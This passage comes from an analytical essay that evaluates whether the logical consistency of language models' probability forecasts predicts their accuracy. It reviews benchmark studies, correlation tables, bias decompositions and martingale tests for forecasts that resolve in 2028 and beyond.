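GPT-4o also wrote the logically related questions. Many checks need two events, and pairing events at random would produce absurd questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040. They therefore had a model rate 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the 200 rated most relevant for each check.

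A further model call checked whether the logical relation held. For example, "at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" does not imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050", because the world's population could fall below 6 billion. A forecaster can therefore give the first statement a higher probability than the second and still be consistent. If such pairs were not removed, the evaluator would wrongly count these forecasts as inconsistent.

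They tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some forecasters stated only a probability and others first reasoned step by step. Most of the models appeared in both versions, which counted as separate forecasters. Every question went to the forecaster in a separate query, so it could not look back at its answer to a related question. Most forecasters faced 5,000 sets of questions, 500 for each of the ten checks. (o1-preview was expensive and faced only 50 per check.)

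These models are now two years old, and their scores are mostly of historical interest. Paleka and colleagues called o1-mini one of the best reasoning models so far, but it failed 58% of the negation checks on the market questions and 52% on the news questions, using the log-market threshold. The relationship between consistency and accuracy is the part of the study that might still hold.

### Conditional checks were the best guide to accuracy

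A correlation of 1 would mean that average violation and Brier score rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Since lower is better for both, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table gives the correlations for the log-market arbitrage score and the frequentist measure.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Log-market: market questions | Log-market: news questions | Frequentist: market questions | Frequentist: news questions |
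|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| And | "P and Q" is no likelier than P or Q alone, and at least P plus Q minus 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
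| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either, and at most P plus Q | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | P times "Q given P" times "R given P and Q" equals "P, Q and R" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
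| All checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two conditional checks have correlations of at least 0.69 in every column. Negation, the simplest check, predicts accuracy well on the market questions, but on the news questions the forecasters with larger negation violations were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Five of the 40 correlations for single checks are negative, all on the news questions.

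Paleka and colleagues do not settle why conditional checks work best, but the forecaster that answers 50% to everything suggests an explanation. It fails only the "but", "conditional" and "double conditional" checks, and on the news questions those are the three whose log-market scores correlate best with accuracy. A weak forecaster can do well on the other checks by staying near 50%, whereas the conditional checks require it to give "P and Q" a suitably low probability.

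Which of two models is more consistent can depend on the check. On the news questions, GPT-4o-mini answering without step-by-step reasoning failed 43% of negation checks and 88% of conditional checks, while o1-mini failed 52% and 66%. An evaluator who tests only negation could easily pick the wrong model.

### Why these correlations are weaker than they look

The correlations come from only 14 forecasters on the market questions and 12 on the news questions. With samples this small, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87 for the combined log-market correlation of 0.62, and −0.12 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.49. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two unrelated forecasters. The 0.92 is also the largest of 40 correlations, so some of it is likely luck. The conditional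 checks did well on both sets of questions, which is more convincing than any single correlation.

General ability might explain much of the relationship between consistency and accuracy. A more capable model could be better at arithmetic and also know more about the world, without either one causing the other. Paleka and colleagues used each model's error rate on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as a baseline. These error rates correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined log-market score had only slightly higher correlations (0.62 and 0.49), and with this few forecasters the difference could easily be due to chance. The conditional check had much higher correlations (0.92 and 0.71). To show that consistency adds information, researchers would want to compare many forecasters with similar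 general ability.

Paleka and colleagues also excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model without step-by-step reasoning. This was reasonable, because a model that is bad at everything would have made the correlation look stronger. But they could only do this because they had the answers. On questions about 2100, nobody can remove the forecasters who are worse than random guessing, so a forecaster who is very confident, very wrong and very consistent would remain in the pool.

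The biggest limitation for our purposes is that each data point is a forecaster, not a forecast. Suppose model A is usually off by 5 points and model B by 15, and B's answers contradict each other more. Consistency violations then predict which model is more accurate. But model A's worst errors could still be in answers that are perfectly consistent with each other, for example because A learned one wrong fact and applied it everywhere. Paleka and colleagues describe a way to measure consistency around a single question, which could be compared with the error on that question, but they report no results for it.

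There is some evidence that consistent errors matter. A 2023 study by Raj and colleagues found little or no correlation between how consistently models answer paraphrased questions and how accurate they are on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions. This isn't surprising, because a model that has absorbed a misconception can repeat it however the question is worded.

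### Fifteen newer models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar found a much stronger relationship among 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked each model for the probabilities of 14 events, each covering one, two or three of those ranges. The models saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and judged each event in a separate session.

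The models' rankings by arbitrage profit per unit stake and by Brier score agreed closely (rank correlation 0.91). Profits ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers consistent would have required moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. Profits differed clearly in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but Brier scores in only 32.

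The Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, about as expected, since nobody can predict much about tomorrow's return on a stock. If the returns followed a bell curve with the standard deviation shown to the models, a forecaster who knew only that curve would expect a score of about 0.205. The profits differ a hundredfold because the randomness of returns doesn't affect them. Consistency checks can therefore distinguish two forecasters with far fewer questions, which makes them useful even when outcomes are available.

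Andrews and Sarkar warn that several models had training data from after the sample period, so those models may have memorized some of the outcomes. A model that had memorized a return would give every related event a probability of 0% or 100%, and those forecasts would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly consistent. Memorization alone could therefore produce a correlation between accuracy and consistency. No model can have memorized most of the returns, because its Brier score would then be far below 0.197. But memorizing the returns for one day in twenty would improve the score by about 0.01, roughly half the gap between the best and worst models. Withholding the stocks' names made recall harder, although the models received the real dates.

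The 0.91 also calls for caution because checks on these 14 events would reveal 79% of the expected squared error if the errors were independent, so measuring inconsistency here is almost the same as measuring error. All the models also had the same 60 returns and could get a sensible answer by counting how many fell in each range. The differences between them probably came mostly from mistakes in doing this. Forecasters who disagree about AI risk have different views of how AI development will go, and a forecaster whose view is wrong can still give consistent probabilities.

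Andrews and Sarkar say they have not shown that the results extend beyond stock returns, or that the models would keep the same order under different prompts. In experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, adding the irrelevant remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased the model's violations.

The subject may matter for accuracy as well. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 25 questions in each of six areas. GPT-4.1 gave the right yes-or-no answer most often on geopolitics (88%) and least often on finance (40%). With 25 questions per area, some of these differences are noise, but if the best forecaster varies by subject, a consistency ranking from one subject cannot match the accuracy ranking in all of them. (Their Brier scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 has a score of 0.40 on geopolitics, but someone who is on the right side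 of 50% in 88% of cases cannot score worse than 0.34, so the stated probabilities must not always have matched the yes-or-no answers.)

### Measuring the error that agreeing answers share

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 models that give probabilities as answers to questions about a text, such as whether a customer is asking for a refund. These questions have known answers and are about the present, not the future. Among the 14 models with a decoder design, the kind behind most chatbots, accuracy varied only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while consistency scores ranged from 64.2 to 83.9 out of 100. Feng also included a dummy model that, like the hypothetical forecaster who answers 50% to everything, ignores the text and gives every option the same probability. It was right 39.8% of the time, which is chance level, but scored 89.4 for consistency, higher than any of the real models.

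An outcome alone does not show how wrong a probability was. If a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, the right probability could have been 60% or 95%. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) avoided this problem by building 1,000 small artificial worlds where the right probability can be calculated exactly.

Each world has four groups of objects. The model receives the number of objects in each group and the probability of the observed evidence for each group, which determine the answer by Bayes' rule. In one example, the groups have 67, 85, 9 and 79 objects, and the evidence has probabilities of 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2. Multiplying each count by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5. Given the evidence, the probability that a randomly drawn object belongs to one of the first two groups is 110/158.5, or 69.4%.

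Chen and Li put this question to Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities, in two equivalent forms. Jev answered 84% to a yes-or-no question and 97% when it had to choose between two options. The answers disagree by 13 points, but they share a larger problem, because both are much too high. For any two answers $p$ and $p'$ to the same question with true probability $q$, the average error splits exactly into two parts:

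$$\frac{|p-q|+|p'-q|}{2}=\frac{|p-p'|}{2}+d$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the truth to the nearer answer, or zero if the truth lies between the two. Without knowing $q$, an evaluator can calculate half the disagreement but not $d$. In the example, the average error is 21.1 points, of which half the disagreement accounts for 6.5 and $d$ for the remaining 14.6.

They repeated this for Jev, for a small open model called Kev, and for both the base version of Qwen3.5-4B and the "posttrained" version, which had further training. The table shows the averages over all 1,000 worlds. Two of the average errors can be calculated from the other columns.

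| System | Disagreement between the two answers | Average error | Share of the error that disagreement reveals | Share of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.19 | 0.19 | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen, base | 0.21 | 0.26 | 42% | 13% |
| Qwen, posttrained | 0.11 | 0.38 | 15% | 3% |
| Kev | 0.06 | 0.29 | 11% | 1% |

If the errors in the two answers were independent with mean zero, disagreement would reveal half of the expected squared error. It revealed between 1% and 23%, so most of the squared error was consistent bias. The two most consistent systems also had the largest errors, and an evaluator who chose Kev over Jev for its greater consistency would have chosen the less accurate system.

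Another comparison had the opposite result. When the systems had to give probabilities for all the categories at once, Kev was more accurate than Jev on average. But the sum of Kev's probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 100% by an average of 51 percentage points, compared with 9 for Jev. An evaluator who relied on the negation check would have chosen the less accurate system here too.

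Chen and Li also tested whether disagreement can be used to pick out a single system's better *answers*. They kept the half of the worlds where a system's two answers were closest together, and acted on the average of the two. For Jev and posttrained Qwen, this led to smaller losses than keeping a random half. Jev was the only system for which it beat the simpler rule of keeping the system's most confident answers. With the penalties they chose for this test, declining every question would have been better than any of these rules.

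Four systems are too few to support broad conclusions, especially when three are built on the same family of small models. The tasks are also arithmetic exercises, and Chen and Li did much of this analysis after seeing their first results. But the study includes clear cases in which the more consistent system was not the more accurate one. It also measures consistent bias directly, which is impossible with ordinary forecasting questions.

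### Giving consistent people more weight

Researchers have used consistency to improve forecasts made by groups of people. People often contradict themselves across related questions, and many skip questions, which makes simple averaging awkward. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proposed looking for the consistent set of probabilities closest, in total squared distance, to all the answers the group gave. On real forecasting data, the method's accuracy was competitive with that of rival methods.

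A person's contradictions could also indicate how much weight to give her forecasts. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues developed this idea in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). They asked people extra related questions, adjusted each person's answers to make them consistent, and gave more weight in the average to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. Across two studies, the pooled forecasts were at best 30% better than a simple average, and that gain reflects both the adjustment and the weighting.

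Weighting can help when some forecasters make larger errors than others. Suppose Ann's answers contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and Bob's contain errors of 15 points. The simple average of their answers has an error of 7.9 points. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so Ann gets 90% and Bob 10%, and the error falls to 4.7 points. We can find these weights without knowing the outcomes, because Bob's larger errors will also cause larger violations of consistency.

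But if Ann and Bob read the same misleading article and both overestimate the risk by 10 points, no choice of weights removes those 10 points. Weighting by consistency could even increase the error. If Ann takes all her answers from the article and Bob relies on his own erratic but independent judgment, Ann will look more consistent and receive more weight.

### Choosing a forecaster and trusting a number

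A correlation across forecasters can justify choosing the more consistent of two. If violations and Brier scores both roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of $r$ means that the more consistent forecaster is also the more accurate one with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The combined log-market correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 correspond to a 66% and 71% chance that the more consistent of two forecasters is also the more accurate. The conditional check's correlation of 0.92 on market questions corresponds to 87%. Someone choosing an AI system for questions about 2060, knowing nothing else about the candidates, should prefer the one with fewer violations, especially on conditional checks. It is unknown how much of this advantage remains over such long horizons. Paleka and colleagues present the extension to longer horizons as a hypothesis, and their own questions about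 2028 have no outcomes yet.

Even a perfect correlation between consistency and average Brier scores would do very little to support a particular estimate, such as a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, because errors in small probabilities barely change the average. A forecaster who says 10% whenever the true probability is 1% has an expected Brier score only 0.0081 worse than someone who says 1%. That is less than half the gap between the best and worst of Andrews and Sarkar's models, which were all forecasting much the same thing. A forecaster could therefore rank near the top for both consistency and accuracy on ordinary questions and still overestimate the probability of every rare catastrophe by a factor of ten.

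## Benchmarks of questions that resolve years ahead

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had all resolved by the end of August 2024. A forecaster that is fairly consistent about the next few months might be less consistent about events years away. Paleka and colleagues therefore built another benchmark from questions that resolve by or in 2028. Anyone can use it to measure a forecaster's consistency now, before the forecaster's accuracy can be scored.

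### Nine hundred questions about 2028

Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the questions. For each question, they gave the model a category, such as geopolitics, a tag, such as "Australia", and several example questions to imitate. They also told it to treat October 1, 2024 as the date of writing. Otherwise it might have asked about events that happened after its training data ended but before that date. Removing near-duplicates and unclear questions left 900. One is whether Australia's GDP will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row before January 1, 2028. Another is whether Switzerland will hold a national referendum on joining the European Union by the same date.

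From these they built 3,000 sets of related questions, 300 for each of their ten checks. One of their example sets with this deadline consists of three questions: whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management, whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy, and whether both will happen.

The paper tabulates long-horizon results for a single forecaster, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step before each answer. The table below shows how often it failed each check, using the log-market threshold for failure. A forecaster just reaches that threshold by giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The paper has no such table for GPT-4o on the 2024 questions, so the other columns show two related models.

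| Check | GPT-4o, questions about 2028 | GPT-4o-mini, 2024 news questions | o1-mini, 2024 news questions | o1-mini, 2024 market questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 49% | 43% | 52% | 58% |
| Paraphrase | 37% | 27% | 53% | 56% |
| Consequence | 7% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| And-or | 46% | 38% | 57% | 65% |
| And | 23% | 20% | 23% | 24% |
| Or | 36% | 13% | 48% | 48% |
| But | 58% | 75% | 63% | 60% |
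| Conditional | 66% | 88% | 66% | 41% |
| Double conditional | 65% | 85% | 54% | 30% |
| Expected evidence | 35% | 27% | 45% | 47% |
| Average score over all checks | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

GPT-4o's contradictions were often large. Its average negation score was 0.033, about what a forecaster gets for answering 50% to a question and 68% to its opposite. It did best on the consequence check, which is easier to pass because it only requires an inequality to hold.

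GPT-4o's average score on the 2028 questions is almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's on news from 2024, so nothing in the table suggests that the longer horizon made GPT-4o much less consistent. The table doesn't rule out some effect, because GPT-4o is the stronger model and might have done better on the 2024 questions. The best evidence against a large effect comes from GPT-4o-mini. Paleka and colleagues ran it and several modified versions on the news, market and 2028 questions, and describe the results as very similar.

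In the two o1-mini columns, the same model failed 41% of conditional checks on one set of 2024 questions and 66% on the other, so the choice of questions matters a lot. A difference of 10 or 20 points between a 2024 benchmark and a 2028 benchmark would therefore be weak evidence about how time to resolution affects consistency.

Consistency holds up over longer horizons, which I think is closer to a warning than a reassurance. Accuracy presumably gets worse for later target dates, but a forecaster who knows nothing about 2028 can still make the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. If consistency stays the same while accuracy falls, we can't use consistency to measure how much accuracy has fallen.

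### Faulty questions and training on the test

Paleka and colleagues call the consistency scores on this benchmark the best available proxy for comparing language models' long-term forecasting ability, but add that many caveats apply. One caveat is that some of the machine-written questions are ambiguous. The question about Australia's GDP, for example, covers October 2024 to January 2028, a period with only three complete calendar years, 2025 to 2027. If the economy grew by at least 3% in each year from 2024 to 2026 but not in 2027, the answer would depend on whether 2024 counts. A model that counts 2024 when it answers the question, but not when it answers the opposite question, will fail the negation check because of the wording.

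Another example in the paper, from outside the 2028 set, is a question about SpaceX landing people on Mars that mistakenly has two deadlines. The title gives "before 2030", but the detailed criteria allow a landing until December 31, 2030. GPT-4o's screening was supposed to catch such conflicts. The forecaster is given both the title and the criteria, so it could reasonably give a higher probability if it goes by the criteria.

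Combined questions are harder still to write. Paleka and colleagues note that only the newest models then could write detailed criteria that matched a combination of two events. They could have avoided the problem by listing the two original questions and stating the logical relation between them, but decided against it because forecasters might behave differently if shown such an unnatural format.

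Some faulty logical links probably also got past the model that checked them. If 5% of the links were faulty and GPT-4o failed every set that contained one, this would add at most five percentage points to each failure rate. That could explain most of the 7% failure rate on the consequence check, but very little of the 49% on negation.

Training on the test is less of a problem here than on ordinary benchmarks, where a leaked answer key lets a model score well without any skill. This benchmark has no answer key yet, and Paleka and colleagues argue that accidental training on it does not automatically invalidate the consistency scores. But a developer could deliberately train a model to give consistent answers to these 3,000 sets of questions, and it would score very well even if every answer were a bad forecast. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a future benchmark keep some of its questions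 secret.

### Stock returns two, five and ten years ahead

Andrews and Sarkar tested longer horizons with GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of their 15 models. As in their main experiment, the model saw 60 daily returns for each stock. It then had to forecast the return on the first trading day after two, five or ten years had passed, instead of the next day's return.

| Day of the return | Mean arbitrage profit per unit stake | 95% confidence interval |
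|---|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| After 2 years | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
| After 5 years | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| After 10 years | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

The profits are three to four times as large for the distant days as for the next day. Making the model's answers consistent would require changing at least one of them by about 0.8 percentage points on average for the distant days, compared with 0.2 for the next day. But there is no sign of an increase between two years and ten, and we would expect one if distance itself caused the violations.

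The prompt had also changed. It now explained that the target was one day's return, not the total return over the intervening years. It also told the model to treat every probability as conditional on the stock still being listed, and language models often get conditional probabilities wrong. Even small changes in wording affect this model. In another experiment, the prompt asked it to consider returns over the next few days, and its forecasts for the first day were significantly more consistent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two. An experiment to isolate the effect of distance would have to describe the next day's return in the same long paragraph and change only the date.

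A single day's return is also an odd choice of distant event. Most long-range questions are hard because many developments accumulate. Whether a company's stock will be worth more in ten years depends on recessions, competitors, new products and much else. Its return on one particular day in 2035 is about as unpredictable as its return tomorrow, so a forecaster could give nearly the same probabilities for both. Andrews and Sarkar wanted to show that their method can be applied to outcomes nobody knows yet, and they did. But their experiment provides very little evidence about whether models can keep a long account of the future consistent.

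Their experiment with two successive days is more informative on this point. Each set of questions covered the four possible ranges for one day's return and four events that specified the returns on both days. In the "linked" sets, the four two-day events together made up exactly one of the single-day events. In the "dispersed" sets, they belonged to different single-day events and did not add up to any of them. The average profit was 0.0021 higher for the linked sets. Part of this increase is expected, because a linked set contains one more equation for the answers to violate, but the increase is as large as the model's entire average violation in the main experiment. Forecasts about the distant future involve many such links, since what happens by 2100 depends on what happens by 2050.

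### Checking one deadline against another

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The later deadline has the higher probability, so she passes the simplest check. But her two answers also determine a third, the chance of a catastrophe in the second half of the century if there is none in the first:

$$P(\text{by 2100}\mid\text{not by 2050})=\frac{0.12-0.10}{1-0.10}\approx 2.2\%$$

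An evaluator can ask her for this number directly. If she answers 5%, she has contradicted herself, because a 10% chance by 2050 and a 5% chance afterwards imply 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5% by 2100.

The evaluator could also ask for the unconditional chance that the catastrophe happens between 2050 and 2100. To be consistent, her answer must be exactly 2%, the difference between her two original answers. These three questions have the same form as Paleka and colleagues' "but" check, with a catastrophe by 2050 as the first event and a catastrophe after 2050 as the second. On the 2028 benchmark, GPT-4o failed 58% of the "but" checks and only 7% of the consequence checks, which include comparisons of deadlines. Adding the question about the interval could therefore uncover many more contradictions.

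One can also convert the answers into *hazard rates*, where a hazard rate is the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Counting from the end of 2026, a 10% chance by the end of 2050 is about 0.44% a year, and a 2.2% chance over the following 50 years is about 0.045% a year. The forecaster has implied that the yearly risk will be about ten times lower after 2050.

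These estimates don't contradict each other, because she may believe that the first few decades of advanced AI are the dangerous ones and that a civilization which survives them will have learned to control it. But if she also expects the yearly risk to stay about the same, her estimates are inconsistent, since a constant risk of 0.44% a year gives about 28% by 2100, not 12%. Most people would not notice this from 10% and 12% alone, but converting the estimates to yearly risks makes it clear.

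Deadline checks can't detect consistent bias either, for example if a forecaster derives all her answers from yearly rates that are ten times too high.

### Checking how forecasts change

Evaluators can also ask the same question repeatedly over months or years. A rational forecaster changes her mind when she learns something, but she should not be able to predict the direction of the change. If she gives an event 10% today and expects to give it 15% on average next month, she already has reason to think that 10% is too low. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. In symbols, if $p_t$ is her forecast at time $t$, then

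$$E[p_{t+1}\mid \text{what she knows at time } t]=p_t.$$

This is the expected evidence check spread out over time, with the forecasts that she might hold later in place of the conditional ones.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this property to derive a test of how much forecasts should move. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) restates their result: on average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the reduction in her uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The proof takes one line. Because $E[p_{t+1}]=p_t$,

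$$E[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2]=E[p_{t+1}^2]-p_t^2=E[\,p_t(1-p_t)-p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\,].$$

The test works over any period, whether or not the question resolves within it, so we can apply it now to forecasts about 2100.

Suppose an AI system's forecast for some event goes 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10. Each of the four changes contributes 0.01, so the movement is 0.04. The uncertainty is 0.09 at both the beginning and the end, so it has not fallen.

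This looks irrational, but it may just be bad luck. Consider a perfectly rational forecaster who starts at 10%. Whenever she is at 10%, the next news report either rules the event out or raises her forecast to 20%, with equal chances. Whenever she is at 20%, the next report either confirms the event, with a chance of 1 in 9, or brings her back to 10%. Her forecast is a martingale, since 0.10 is the average of 0 and 0.20, and 0.20 is 1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 0.10. After at most four reports, there are five possible histories:

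| Forecasts | Probability of this history | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0 | 50.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 1 | 5.6% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0 | 22.2% | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 1 | 2.5% | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 | 19.8% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The suspicious zigzag happens about 20% of the time. The excess movement isn't zero in any of the histories, but its probability-weighted average is exactly zero. Researchers therefore average the excess over many questions and test whether the result differs from zero. The questions should also cover different subjects, because a surprising AI release might move a forecaster's answers to fifty AI questions, and those fifty changes would be closer to one observation than to fifty.

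*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* uses the time left until a question resolves to sort weak evidence from strong. It finds that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. If this also holds for very distant questions, we should expect forecasts about 2100 to move too much, because most of this year's news is only weak evidence about 2100.

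### Noise, survival and shifting dates

A language model's answers can vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose each answer is the model's underlying forecast plus an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Each change between two answers then includes two errors, which add $2\sigma^2$ to the expected movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies tests of this kind to language models, credits Augenblick and Rabin with this formula. The noise doesn't affect the expected fall in uncertainty, because it lowers the measured uncertainty by the same amount at the beginning and at the end.

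If random errors in a model's answers have a standard deviation of three percentage points, each change between answers adds 0.0018 to the movement on average. A model that answers the same question every week for a year would accumulate about 0.094 from noise alone, whereas a rational forecaster who starts at 10% has an expected movement of at most 0.09 over the whole life of the question. An evaluator should therefore ask the question several times on the same day, estimate the noise, and subtract its contribution. This correction matters less for models whose answers vary little. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of their questions.

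Even rational forecasts of extinction tend to drift downwards in the histories that evaluators can collect. The forecaster above gives an existential catastrophe a 10% chance by 2050 and a 12% chance by 2100. If there is no catastrophe by 2050, and she has learned nothing else, her forecast for 2100 should fall to 2.2%. If the yearly risk is constant until 2050, her forecast should already have fallen to about 8% after ten years without a catastrophe. This decline doesn't violate the martingale property, because there was also a 10% chance that her forecast would rise to 100%, and 10% × 1 + 90% × 0.022 is 12%. But if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be around to record the rise, so evaluators can only collect histories in which humanity survived. An evaluator who doesn't account for this would conclude that even rational forecasters started too high.

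People often follow forecasts of general AI by watching the median date, the date by which forecasters think its arrival is 50% likely. A shift of several years in one direction does not by itself show an error in the earlier forecasts, because a median need not be a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value. Suppose an engineer thinks that a technology has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and a test next year will show which. Her median is 2030 today and will be either 2030 or 2060 after the test, so she expects it to move 12 years later on average. Her probability of arrival by 2040 is a martingale. It is 60% today, and its expected value after the test is also 60%, since it has a 60% chance of rising to 100% and a 40% chance of falling to 0%.

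A shifting median date is therefore weak evidence at best. Evaluators should instead track the probability of the event happening by a fixed deadline, and do this for many questions, since a single long run of revisions in the same direction could also result from several real surprises.

### Drift within a single answer

A related test looks at how a model's opinion changes while it reasons about one question. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compared the opinion a model expressed at an early point in its reasoning, $b_{\text{prior}}$, with the opinion it expressed later. They then fitted a straight line to the changes:

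$$\Delta b=\beta_1\,b_{\text{prior}}+\beta_0+\epsilon$$

The Martingale Score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero if the starting opinion does not predict the change. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model's reasoning reinforces its starting opinion. The paper calls this *belief entrenchment*.

The tests covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of problem. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and problem had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket, 0.086 for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and 0.103 for opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. The score is a slope per step of reasoning.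 At 0.037, if a model starts at 80% on one question and 20% on another, the 60-point gap widens by about 2.2 points at each step.

Telling the models to think critically hardly helped overall, lowering the average score from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. But when two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero, so entrenchment seems to depend on how the model reasons.

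On the forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. For step-by-step reasoning, the fitted line predicts a Brier score slightly better than random guessing at a slope of zero and worse than random guessing at a slope of 0.04. All of these setups forecast poorly, so it is unclear whether the relationship holds for good forecasters. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the same relationship for paper acceptance.

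A positive score also does not show which opinion was wrong. Suppose a model starts at 60% on questions where the answer is "yes" 80% of the time, and ends at 80% after some reasoning. The change was predictable, so the model gets a positive score, but its final answers are better than its first ones, which were too close to 50%.

The measurement method could produce some of this pattern. The probability at each step came from another model, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and rated how strongly it favored "yes". If it rated cautious opening sentences too close to 50%, the models would seem to grow more confident as they reasoned. Its ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of other models and two human raters, which makes gross errors unlikely, but all the raters could share the same bias.

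He and colleagues deliberately gave the models no new evidence during the reasoning and leave responses to outside evidence for future work. That experiment would be more useful for long-horizon questions. One could give the same model the news up to January, then up to February, and so on, and ask each time about 2050. Noise would matter here too, because an answer that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope below zero and makes the model appear to overreact. To avoid this, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* uses the answer before the starting one as a statistical substitute for it, because the random error in that earlier answer doesn't affect the change.

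### What January 2028 could show

When the 2028 questions resolve, researchers will be able to check whether the models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate. They could also measure how much of the error was consistent bias by comparing each set's consistency violation with the errors in its answers. This would be the first such comparison on the benchmark's own questions, more than three years from the date of writing.

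Keeping that distance requires forecasts from models whose training data contains nothing after October 2024. Researchers can still get these forecasts today, because the Llama 3.1 models that Paleka and colleagues tested are available for download, and a downloaded model gets no new information unless it has internet access. More recent models will have been trained on much more information about 2025 and 2026, so the benchmark tests them over a shorter period. In October 2026, the deadline is less than 15 months away. After the deadline, the training data of new models will include many of the answers, so their scores will no longer measure forecasting.

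The number of models matters more than the number of questions when estimating the correlation between consistency and accuracy, because each model contributes only one point, even with 900 questions. If the measured correlation were 0.6, it would take about 30 independent models to exclude a true value of 0.3 with 95% confidence. Models from the same company, or the same model with different prompts, would add less information.

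Researchers should also compare the Brier scores with those of a forecaster who gives every question the same probability. Many questions about whether something new will happen by a deadline resolve "no". If only 10% of these resolve "yes", answering 10% to all of them gives a Brier score of 0.09, which would look impressive next to the usual baseline of 0.25 for always answering 50%.

A good result in 2028 would extend the evidence from months to about three years, but estimates of AI risk often concern the next 25 or 75 years.

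### Forecasting the past with old text

Researchers could, in principle, test forecasts over decades without waiting. They could train several language models only on text written before 1930, ask them to forecast the world in 1960, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Measuring the models' consistency as well could show directly whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate over a 30-year horizon.

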